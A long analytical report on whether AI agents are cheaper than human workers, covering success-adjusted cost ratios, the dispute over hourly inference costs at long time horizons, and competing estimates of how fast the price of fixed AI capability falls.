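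The basic flaw in most cost ratios is that the human price buys finished work and the AI price buys an attempt. How much this matters depends on where the buyer sets the standard. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages and other files, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model. Yet it met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A buyer who insisted on every criterion would pay for about 33 attempts per accepted result, compared with about six at the same model's 15.8% rate on the freelance projects. (The tasks differ as well, so the stricter standard explains only part of the gap.)

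Two agents with the same price and success rate can still differ a good deal in what they cost to use, because some failures are harder to spot than others. In the original tests on freelance projects, 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, which a client would notice on opening them. Invented figures take far longer to find.

For physical work, unlike office work, price does seem to be the obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and that they are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks. In the office-work comparisons, AI attempts cost very little, but too few produce acceptable results.

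### Benchmark runs that cost more than they need to

Benchmarks also make AI look too expensive, because the people who run them usually want the highest score and have little reason to save money. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens in the Artificial Analysis tests, almost four times the median for competing models. METR's headline tests don't account for cost either. An ordinary buyer would look for cheaper ways to get the same work done.

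To reduce inference costs, O'Shei recommends starting with a cheap model and calling the expensive one only when the cheap one fails. Suppose a $2 model can do 60% of the tasks and an automatic test catches its failures. If Fable 5.2 does the other 40% at $26.54 each, the average inference cost is $12.62 per task, less than half the cost of using Fable 5.2 every time. If a person has to do the checking at $20 a time, the 40% of tasks that are redone need a second check, which adds an average of $8 per task and reduces the saving from about $14 to $6.

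Asking the model to think less is riskier. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did better work with more reasoning effort. They also raised GPT-5's success rate against human experts by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work more rigorously. On a seven-hour task, a five-point gain saves the expert an average of 0.35 hours of rework, worth $21 at $60 an hour, so a firm should be willing to spend nearly $21 more on inference to get it. A benchmark's heavy use of tokens may therefore be close to what a sensible buyer would choose for long tasks done by well-paid people. The bias is more serious for short or poorly paid work, where a human might charge only $21 for the whole task.

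### The ratios side by side

The ratio in this table is the AI cost divided by the human price. The rows that include failures and checking come from the calculations above. The GDPval rows set the token cost to zero, and both Remote Labor Index rows use the $26.54 cost of a run on a different benchmark.

| Comparison | Human price | AI cost | Ratio | Includes failures? | Includes checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
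| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o agent | $24.79 | $0.94 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | $24.79 | $2.39 | 0.10 | No | No |
| Same Claude agent, assuming half of attempts succeed | $24.79 | $44.78 | 1.81 | Yes | Yes, for AI only |
| GDPval, one try, then the expert does it | 7 hours | 4.7 hours | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| GDPval, up to three tries | 7 hours | 2.8 to 5.7 hours | 0.40 to 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
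| Remote Labor Index, one run | $632.60 | $26.54 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Remote Labor Index, a freelancer redoes failures | $632.60 | $418 to $549 | 0.66 to 0.87 | Yes | Yes, for AI only |
| Epoch AI's office tasks, October 2026 | Staff pay | Any amount | None, as no result was acceptable | Yes | Yes |

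## Whether longer tasks cost more per hour of human work

An eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. If the AI cost of a task also rises in proportion to its length, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same as models take on longer work. If AI cost rises faster than that, each new model is less competitive at the limit of its ability than the last, and cost becomes a stronger brake on deployment as AI improves. Ord and a 2026 reply to him both used METR's data but reached opposite conclusions.

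In an early METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of successful runs with the pay of a Google engineer, which they put at $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than 10% of the engineer's pay for the same work, or under $14.36 for a one-hour task. The researchers concluded that agents could use much more inference and still compete with experts on price.

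That figure pools tasks that take a person seconds with tasks that take many hours, so it can't show whether the ratio rises with length. Kwa and colleagues also plotted success against spending. Every model did better with a larger budget, but most leveled off far below the limit. The plot left out OpenAI's o3, the most expensive model in Ord's analysis.

### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's essay relies on a chart that METR published with its results for GPT-5. The horizontal axis is the most that an agent may spend on any one task, and the vertical axis is the 50% time horizon it reaches within that limit. A run that hasn't finished when it hits the limit counts as a failure. Each model's curve climbs steeply and then flattens. The curve for people is nearly straight, because twice the wages buy about twice the work. Ord then calculates

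hourly cost = spending limit / time horizon at that limit

A model with a two-hour horizon at a $20 limit therefore costs $10 an hour.

Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. A model's sweet spot is where its curve touches the cheapest line it reaches. Up to that point, doubling the spending limit more than doubles the horizon, and beyond it the gain is smaller. Ord puts the saturation point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the horizon would take about 1,000 times as much money. He acknowledges that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

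Human engineers cost $120 an hour at best on this chart. The sweet spots range from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Past the sweet spot, costs climb quickly. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its plateau begins, and the OpenAI models cost much more:

| Model | Task length | Hourly cost | Implied spending limit | Wages at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $90 |
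| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $180 |

For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times as long needs a limit about 25 times as high. On tasks as long as its full horizon, o3 costs nearly three times as much as an engineer and fails half the time.

When Ord compared the models, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and inferred that practical use will fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. For example, if horizons tripled every year while the cost of reaching them rose fivefold, the hourly cost would rise by two thirds a year. At that rate, an hourly cost of $12 would reach $120 in about four and a half years.

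Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than the others, and noticed that METR had apparently estimated their costs from the prices of an older model, o1. Such an error would multiply all of a model's hourly costs by the same factor. If the true prices were a quarter of the estimates, o3 would cost $88 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $30 on two-hour tasks. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, though models with longer horizons still tend to use more tokens.

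Ord also had data on only a handful of models, and he compared hourly cost with horizon length, not release date. Some models submitted their answers only when the budget was nearly gone, so their curves jump at the end and it is hard to tell where the plateau starts.

### A bigger bill at the same rate

If a model costs $3 to run on a one-hour task and $24 on an eight-hour task, its cost per hour of human work is the same for both. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people often confuse this harmless growth in total cost with a rise in AI's cost relative to a person's. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, expects the cost of running a model to grow in proportion to what a person would be paid for the same task, up to some task length, after which further gains get much more expensive. On this view, a better model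 mainly extends the range of task lengths over which the hourly cost stays constant.

Redwood also expects a range, mostly in easy-to-check work, where doubling the horizon takes eight times as much inference. In that range, each doubling would quadruple the hourly cost. The charts illustrating all this use invented data, so the post explains what to look for but doesn't settle the dispute.

### The reply to Ord

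A more detailed reply, which also appeared on Redwood's blog, used METR's records of individual runs. Its author selected each model's successful runs on tasks that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon, and divided each run's inference cost by the human cost of the task. For current frontier models, the ratio was roughly 3%, or about $3.60 per hour of human work at the $120 hourly wage Ord used. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and this held when the range of task lengths was wider or narrower.

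The reply also tests what happens to METR's trend if a firm refuses to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. It defines an affordable horizon, the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a success is within budget ≥ 50%

The affordable horizon is shorter than the ordinary one because it counts only successes within budget. If 80% of a model's successes at some task length are within budget, the model has to succeed 62.5% of the time at that length for half of its attempts to count. But horizons doubled at about the same rate, every 3.0 to 3.3 months, with no cap and with caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of human cost. A cap that halved every model's horizon would set the trend back by one doubling, or about three months.

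The tightest cap, 1/32 or 3.1%, is close to the typical ratio, so about half of a typical model's successes near its horizon would be over budget. Some models had no affordable horizon under the strict caps and dropped out of the calculation, so the trend at 1/32 covers only the cheaper models. That is enough for the reply's purpose, since a firm needs only one affordable model, but it doesn't mean that the typical frontier model would lose little under such a cap.

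### Why the two methods disagree

GPT-5 solved tasks that take humans one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, or 86 cents an hour for a 90-minute task. By Ord's method, its time horizon reaches one to two hours only when the spending limit is more than $10 per task, so the same work appears to cost at least $6.67 an hour.

The two figures differ because a horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length. Suppose a model's successes always cost exactly $1 per hour of human work, and it sometimes solves eight-hour tasks for $8 each. With a $5 limit, those runs count as failures, which lowers the whole fitted curve and shortens the horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With an $8 limit, they count as successes, and the horizon rises to, say, an hour and a half. Ord's formula then divides $8 by 1.5 hours and gives $5.33 an hour, although every success cost $1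 an hour. The limit comes from the longest tasks the model can solve, but the formula divides it by the length of much shorter ones. For GPT-5, most of the growth in the horizon above a $10 limit came from tasks of four to 16 hours.

In the reply, a version of Ord's method applied to the run-level data gave $5 to $59 an hour across the models, 9 to 64 times the median cost of actual successes near each model's horizon. Even the top of that range is half an engineer's wage, so much of the $350 for o3 probably came from the borrowed o1 prices. The overstatement also varies about sevenfold between models, so the method alone could produce a severalfold difference in hourly cost between two of them. This criticism seriously weakens the case for Ord's upward trend. Ord commented on a draft of the reply, but that doesn't mean he accepts its conclusion.

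Still, a buyer can see from a spending limit how much a failure can cost, which the median success doesn't show. Suppose half of GPT-5's attempts at a task of an hour and a half succeed for $1.29 and the others run until they hit a $10 limit. Each success then costs $11.29, or $7.53 an hour, which is much nearer to the figure from Ord's method than to 86 cents, but still only 6% of an engineer's wage. In METR's data, counting failed attempts raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures are also expensive, and made little difference for most other models.

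### Cheap successes

A more serious problem with measuring costs only on successful runs is that this can leave out the most expensive tasks. Suppose that half of all two-hour tasks would cost a model $2 each to finish and the other half would cost $400 each. If the model solves the cheap ones and gives up on the rest, its successes cost less than 1% of the $240 that an engineer would charge per task. A better model might do the same with four-hour tasks, in which case the ratio would stay below 1% and the data would still exclude the expensive half. A model by definition fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon, so this selection effect could be large.

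The reply offers two defenses. One uses the 80% horizon, where a model fails only one task in five, so there is less room for selection. The ratios there are also well below 1 and show no upward trend, which is good evidence that selection doesn't explain the whole result. o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive at this level, but some of that may be due to METR's software. Kwa and colleagues report that the agent they built around o1 wrote six candidate commands at each step and scored each twice, while the standard agent wrote one.

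The other defense is that a firm can set a low spending cap and collect only the cheap successes. It can, but people still have to do the remaining tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. With a perfect test for failures and enough retries, a firm could get GPT-5 to complete about two thirds of these tasks. For two-hour tasks at $120 an hour, it would still pay an average of $80 in wages per task, a third of the original $240.

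The reply makes a strong case that the work models can already do is cheap, and that it has stayed cheap as tasks got longer. It can't show what the third of tasks that GPT-5 never solved would cost, because there are no successful runs to price.

### How reliable the ratios are

METR's records give a total token count for each run without separating input from output. The reply multiplies this total by the simple average of the input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. This could greatly overstate the cost of an agent that uses most of its tokens to reread its own history. The 60-step run in the earlier example used 4.2 million tokens, so at the average of its $5 and $25 prices per million tokens, it would appear to cost $63 instead of $4.15. The real error is probably much smaller, because the method gave reasonable estimates for the few tasks where METR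 had recorded the exact cost. OpenRouter also charged twice Anthropic's own price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both errors make AI look too expensive, so they don't weaken the claim that it is cheap.

The human side of the ratio is a bigger concern because METR thinks its human times are probably too long. The people it hires are skilled but start each task with little background, unlike someone who works on the same software every day. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a few problems from METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If a model costs 3% as much as a contractor, it costs 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer paid the same hourly wage.

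Checking also takes up a larger share of an expert's time. The maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each attempt at problems they could mostly fix in five to 20 minutes. At $120 an hour, a ten-minute fix is worth $20 and each check would cost $7. At a 50% success rate, checking would cost $14 per accepted result, before inference. The experiment was tiny and its models are now old, but it suggests that a firm with experienced staff would save much less than the 3% ratio implies.

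If METR overestimates human times by the same factor for every task, the level of the ratio changes but its trend stays flat. But the error could grow with task length, and there is little data to check this. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the new version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR also warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with this collection. The flat ratio is therefore well supported for tasks of minutes to a few hours, but is an extrapolation for tasks of a week.

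Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The difference may be growing. Naam found that between June and October 2026, horizons for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. A model's cost ratio on a firm's own two-hour tasks might therefore be very different from its ratio on METR's.

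### When more spending stops helping

In July 2026, METR compared people and agents at equal budgets (METR, 2026). Its measure is the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress for the money below that budget, and the person makes more above it.

The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two regular contributors told METR that making training 1% faster takes around 16 hours of work, so METR priced a 1% gain at roughly $2,500. Agents then tried to beat a record of 85.56 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR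 repeated the measurements.

For $3,000, a person would make the training about 1.2% faster. If an agent got that far and then stalled while its spending rose to $10,000, each 1% would have cost over $8,300, more than three times the human price. In this case, the agent's cost relative to a person's rises with the size of the job, much as in Ord's curves. But cheaper tokens wouldn't help much, because experiments on rented hardware made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more economical setup would have lowered the spending without changing the expenditure horizon much or producing a better final result.

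METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, paying for a second run gains little, while a person can keep making progress. If so, the high cost at the end of the curve reflects the agent's limited ability. A sensible buyer would never pay it, because they would switch to a person once the next dollar bought more from the person, which happens before the two totals meet. By the same logic, no employer would pay $350 an hour for o3. They would use it for shorter tasks, where its hourly cost is much lower, and hire a person for the longer ones.

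This evidence comes from one contest and a rough estimate of what human progress costs, and METR tested agents only working alone, not assisting people. Ord's worry would be more serious if an agent kept improving as its inference spending approached a person's wages. In that case, a larger budget could produce a longer time horizon, and METR says the horizon would be meaningful only with a stated budget.

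## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

An expensive first system delays deployment for long only if it stays expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that the burden may not last, because the dollar cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from 7% to 900-fold. They differ mostly because researchers have measured different things.

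### The cheapest way to reach a score

One way to measure the fixed-capability price is to pick a benchmark score and record, at each date, the least a buyer has to spend to reach it. Suppose the score is 75%, and in January the only model that reaches it costs 30 cents a question. In June a new model scores 85% at 20 cents a question, or 76% at 5 cents when its user tells it to reason less. The price of a 75% score has fallen sixfold in five months, even if neither developer changed its prices. A model that scored 74% at 4 cents a question would not lower the price further, because it falls short of 75%.

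*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Luke Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, applied this threshold method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives yearly falls of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

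The main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would have cut it about 47-fold, so the example is far from typical.

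The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the slowdown between those points is steady, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and ninefold in the second. This counts against the argument that cost will hold back deployment, because an ability is most expensive when its price is falling fastest.

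The price falls unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An employer waiting for a particular ability to become affordable could see the price barely move for a year and then fall steeply.

Most of these benchmarks are exams or puzzles, but the method gives similar results on a broader index. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by Benjamin Dichter, uses the cost per task on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Multi-step agent work counts for 34% of the index score. The cost of reaching one level of the index fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop. Dichter puts the typical fall over a full year at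 about thirtyfold. He also priced a real job, which was reading about 10,000 scientific papers to decide whether each had reused a certain dataset. The job cost a little over $100 in August, while the same quality of reading would have cost several thousand dollars in March.

The threshold method is biased because it always picks the cheapest of many models on one test, and that model tends to be unusually good at the test for its price. A small model trained on similar questions can pass the threshold but be less useful on other tasks than the large model it replaces. Roodman and Bye think their figures are reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact.

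### Slower estimates from benchmark bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. They worked out what it would have cost to run each model on a benchmark, by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest prices that any provider charged at the time. Then they fitted the equation

log(benchmark price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × *t*

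where *t* is the date and logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The logit stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient *β*₂ is the yearly change in log price for an unchanged score. For the main estimates, they dropped any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
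|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A factor below one means the price rose, so the data on software problems are compatible with no fall in price. Unfortunately, the software benchmark is the one closest to paid work.

The data end in November 2025, before the drop on FrontierMath and the release of GPT-5.6 Luna. Epoch's 13-fold average is inside the interval for mathematics and only just outside the one for science, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. They also agree that prices fall fastest at high levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

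The highest estimates come from an older study by Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token of models that reached fixed scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch noted at the time that the fastest drops were all recent and might not persist.

Falling token prices overstate the drop in cost per question if newer models use more tokens. If the token price drops tenfold while the model uses four times as many tokens, the cost per question drops only 2.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower figures. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark and left out 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

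### A price index for all models on sale

Economists who measure inflation face a similar problem with any product that keeps improving. The usual method for software is a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares such an index with one that adjusts for quality, using list prices per token for 496 models between January 2025 and July 2026.

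The matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms). Providers seldom change the price of an existing model. They release a better one at about the same price, and the index doesn't capture the improvement because it has no earlier price for the new model.

The quality-adjusted index comes from a regression:

log(price) = *α* + *β* × capability + *δ*(month) + error

Zhu estimated each model's capability as a single number from its scores on dozens of benchmarks. The coefficient *β* is the price premium for greater capability, and the month terms *δ* show how the price of a model of constant capability changes over time. Zhu re-estimated the equation over successive 13-month windows because the premium also changes.

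This index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale became much more capable. At the market premium for capability, that improvement was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year, leaving a net fall of 0.51.

All of the fall happened in 2025, half of it in February and September alone, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so there was no measurable fall. CatalystNeuro's 56-fold drop happened over almost the same months.

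Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Zhu was also able to test the soundness of nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years. This could mean that test questions had leaked into the training data, though newer models differ from older ones in other ways too. Leaving out the six suspect benchmarks kept the models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the distances between them. An index of this kind depends on those distances because it puts a value on each gain in capability. Without the suspect benchmarks, the yearly fall was 0.34, and the interval included zero. The rate ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, or from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error and which benchmarks were in the scale.

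The first version of the paper, from September 2026, also reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu withdrew this claim in the November version. The new estimates of the price per task range from a fall of 0.58 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same count for all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given score in Epoch's study between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu concludes that the data can't test Epoch's result, so the paper is not evidence against a 13-fold fall.

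### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | What it follows | Unit | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest model at a given score | Token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest model and setting at a given score | Question | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Models not yet beaten on both price and score | Benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | All models with price and benchmark data | Token | 1.7-fold (40%) |
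| Zhu, matched-model | The same model over time | Token | 1.07-fold (7%) |

If an AI system starts out ten times too expensive, a 13-fold yearly fall in price closes the gap in 11 months, while a 40% yearly fall takes four and a half years.

Part of the difference is between the price of the cheapest model and the average price. When Gundlach and colleagues put the beaten models back into their regression, the yearly fall in price shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA and from 11.7-fold to 7-fold on mathematics. A single cheap release can sharply lower the price of a fixed level of performance while hundreds of other models stay on sale at their old prices. Most of those older prices don't matter to a buyer who can switch.

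But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. Among those above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by only 37% a year. Above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57%. Several models had already reached both levels at the start, so the steep early drop that Roodman and Bye describe may have been over by then. Price per token also leaves out savings from using fewer tokens. If a new model answers a question with a tenth of the tokens at the same token price, the cost per question falls by 90%, but Zhu's measure doesn't change.

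The choice of models can matter even more than either of these. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found a quality-adjusted price fall of 1.94 in logs, or sevenfold, which is in the range of Gundlach and colleagues' results. When Zhu gave more weight to the most heavily used models, the fall was over 21-fold. Both figures have wide intervals, and the usage records come from a single marketplace, OpenRouter. Still, they suggest that an average over all models on sale understates the gains of people who buy tokens.

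Contaminated benchmarks bias the estimates in the opposite direction. They can make a cheap new model look as good as an expensive old one, which would overstate the price decline in both the threshold studies and Zhu's index. Neither Epoch's summary nor *The Price of Progress* corrects for this.

The cost per question is a better guide than the price per token for an employer replacing workers, since employers buy finished work. The threshold rate applies to an employer who tries each new release and switches as soon as a cheaper one is good enough. A firm that stays with the model it first installed gets the matched-model rate of 7% a year. Most firms will be somewhere in between, because they have to test a new model on their own work before switching, and a benchmark score is only a rough guide to how it will do.

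Even the full 13-fold fall applies only to the cost of inference. A year of decline at Epoch's rate would cut the earlier figure of $48 per accepted result by just 15%, because most of that cost is human review.

### What makes a fixed level cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall into three parts. They start with open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Hosts of the same open model compete directly, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to serve, and the trend in these prices should mostly reflect technology. Dividing that trend by the fall in hardware prices leaves the part due to better algorithms. The further fall among all models, proprietary ones included, is then a rough measure of competition:

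science questions: 1.4 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

competition mathematics: 1.4 (chips) × 3.3 (algorithms) × 2.5 (competition) ≈ 11.7

The uncertainty is large. On science questions, the 90% interval for algorithms runs from 1.5 to 6.8. "Algorithms" here means whatever the other two parts don't explain, so it lumps together smaller models, better serving software and shorter reasoning.

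**Better chips.** The factor of 1.4 assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. The work cited for this instead reports performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3 and would leave about 3.5 for algorithms. Either way, hardware alone would take more than six years to cut a price tenfold. But raw computing speed may understate the gain for agents. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the world's capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

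In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a small one to give the same answers. The small model is cheaper to run because it does fewer calculations for each token. Small models account for much of the recent fall in prices. Zhu attributes two thirds of the May 2025 drop in the quality-adjusted index to GPT-4.1 nano and 43% of the September drop to GPT-5 nano, each the smallest model in its family. However, price data can't show whether OpenAI used distillation to train them.

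Distillation supports both sides of the argument about cost. A new ability will tend to appear in an expensive form, as Ord expects, because somebody has to build the large model first. But once that model exists, developers can use it to train a cheaper replacement.

Developers can also make a large model cheaper to run by using a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sections. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open models, this design offered the best value at moderate and high scores, while conventional models were cheapest for low scores. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models in their data were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

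**Serving software.** A chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, but one fetch can serve many users if the provider groups their requests. Providers can also store each parameter with fewer digits, so there is less to fetch, or have a small model draft several tokens that the large one checks in a single pass. These techniques lower the cost of serving a model that has already been trained, and the provider can keep the saving or pass it on. Gundlach and colleagues do not estimate their effect separately.

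**Shorter reasoning.** A developer can train a model to reach the answer in fewer steps, and a buyer can request less reasoning when a task doesn't need it. CatalystNeuro lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 33.9 points on the Intelligence Index with low reasoning effort, 47.0 with high effort and 50.1 with very high effort. A buyer who needs only 47 points can choose high effort and avoid paying for the extra tokens that very high effort uses. Epoch's method captures these savings because, according to Zhu, it searches across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

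**Competition.** Roodman and Bye suggest that the first developer to reach a level of performance can charge a premium until rivals catch up. This would explain why prices fall fastest at the start. Some direct evidence supports this. Among models that score 40% to 60% on GPQA, Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden drop in proprietary prices with no matching drop for open models, which is hard to explain by better technology. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* describes a similar break around May 2024 on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and suggests that cheap open models had forced down the prices of later proprietary ones.

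Competition can remove a model's premium over its serving cost only once. If the price starts at four times the cost, rivals can cut it fourfold, but after that it can fall only as fast as the cost does. Roodman and Bye found a 4.7-fold yearly fall for two-year-old performance levels, about the same as the fall for open models in both science and mathematics. The match may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the premium were gone by then. For an ability that has been on the market for a while, a fall of about fivefold a year is probably a safer assumption than 13-fold.

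Prices can also fall below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have covered AI companies' losses to a greater extent than they did for the other technologies in the comparison. He expects the curve would be much flatter if the price included those losses. Prices for open models also fell more than fourfold a year, and subsidies are a weaker explanation there because a company hosting someone else's model has less reason to lose money on it.

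## Whether price declines reach the most capable systems

The price of each level of AI ability can fall every year while each new level starts out expensive. A 13-fold yearly fall in price helps an employer who wants an ability that is already on sale, but an employer waiting for the first AI able to do a whole job also needs to know what that AI will cost when it is released.

Suppose the best model costs $10 per task in its first year, and the price of any given level of capability then falls tenfold a year. Suppose also that each year's new best model costs twice as much per task at launch as the one before.

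| What the employer buys | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same level throughout | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| The newest level each year | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| The level that was newest a year earlier | | $1 | $2 |

An employer who stays at one capability level pays 99% less after two years, but one who always buys the newest level pays four times as much as at the start. Staying a year behind costs a twentieth as much as buying the newest level, but that cost also doubles every year because launch prices double.

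### List prices of frontier models

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023. Its best model in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $40, and so does Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The price of a top model has therefore fallen by only a third in more than three and a half years.

| Model | Released | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60 |
| o3-pro | 2025 | $80 |
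| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | $25 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $40 |

Prices dropped in 2025 and then rose again. Anthropic sold Opus 4.5 for a third of its predecessor's price, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. But GPT-5.2 cost 1.4 times as much as the model before it, according to Introl's *GPT-5.2*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5's token prices were double those of Opus 4.8 and that it scored 5.7% higher.

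Meanwhile, the tier below the top got much cheaper. OpenAI's Sol models cost $30 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). By late September, they cost $10 and were more capable.

### Cost per task at the top of the index

List prices don't reflect how many tokens a model uses, but the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index does. This cost has risen steeply for the best models, partly because the tests have changed.

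| Model | Index version 4.1 | Index version 4.2 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.14 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.76 | $7.63 | $10.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.67 | $3.26 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | $26.54 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task when the model launched on September 1, 2026. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put it at $7.63. Between the two dates, the firm changed its index, adding harder work such as multi-week office projects with thousands of files. A person would also charge more for those projects, so the part of the increase due to harder work doesn't mean that AI has become more expensive relative to people.

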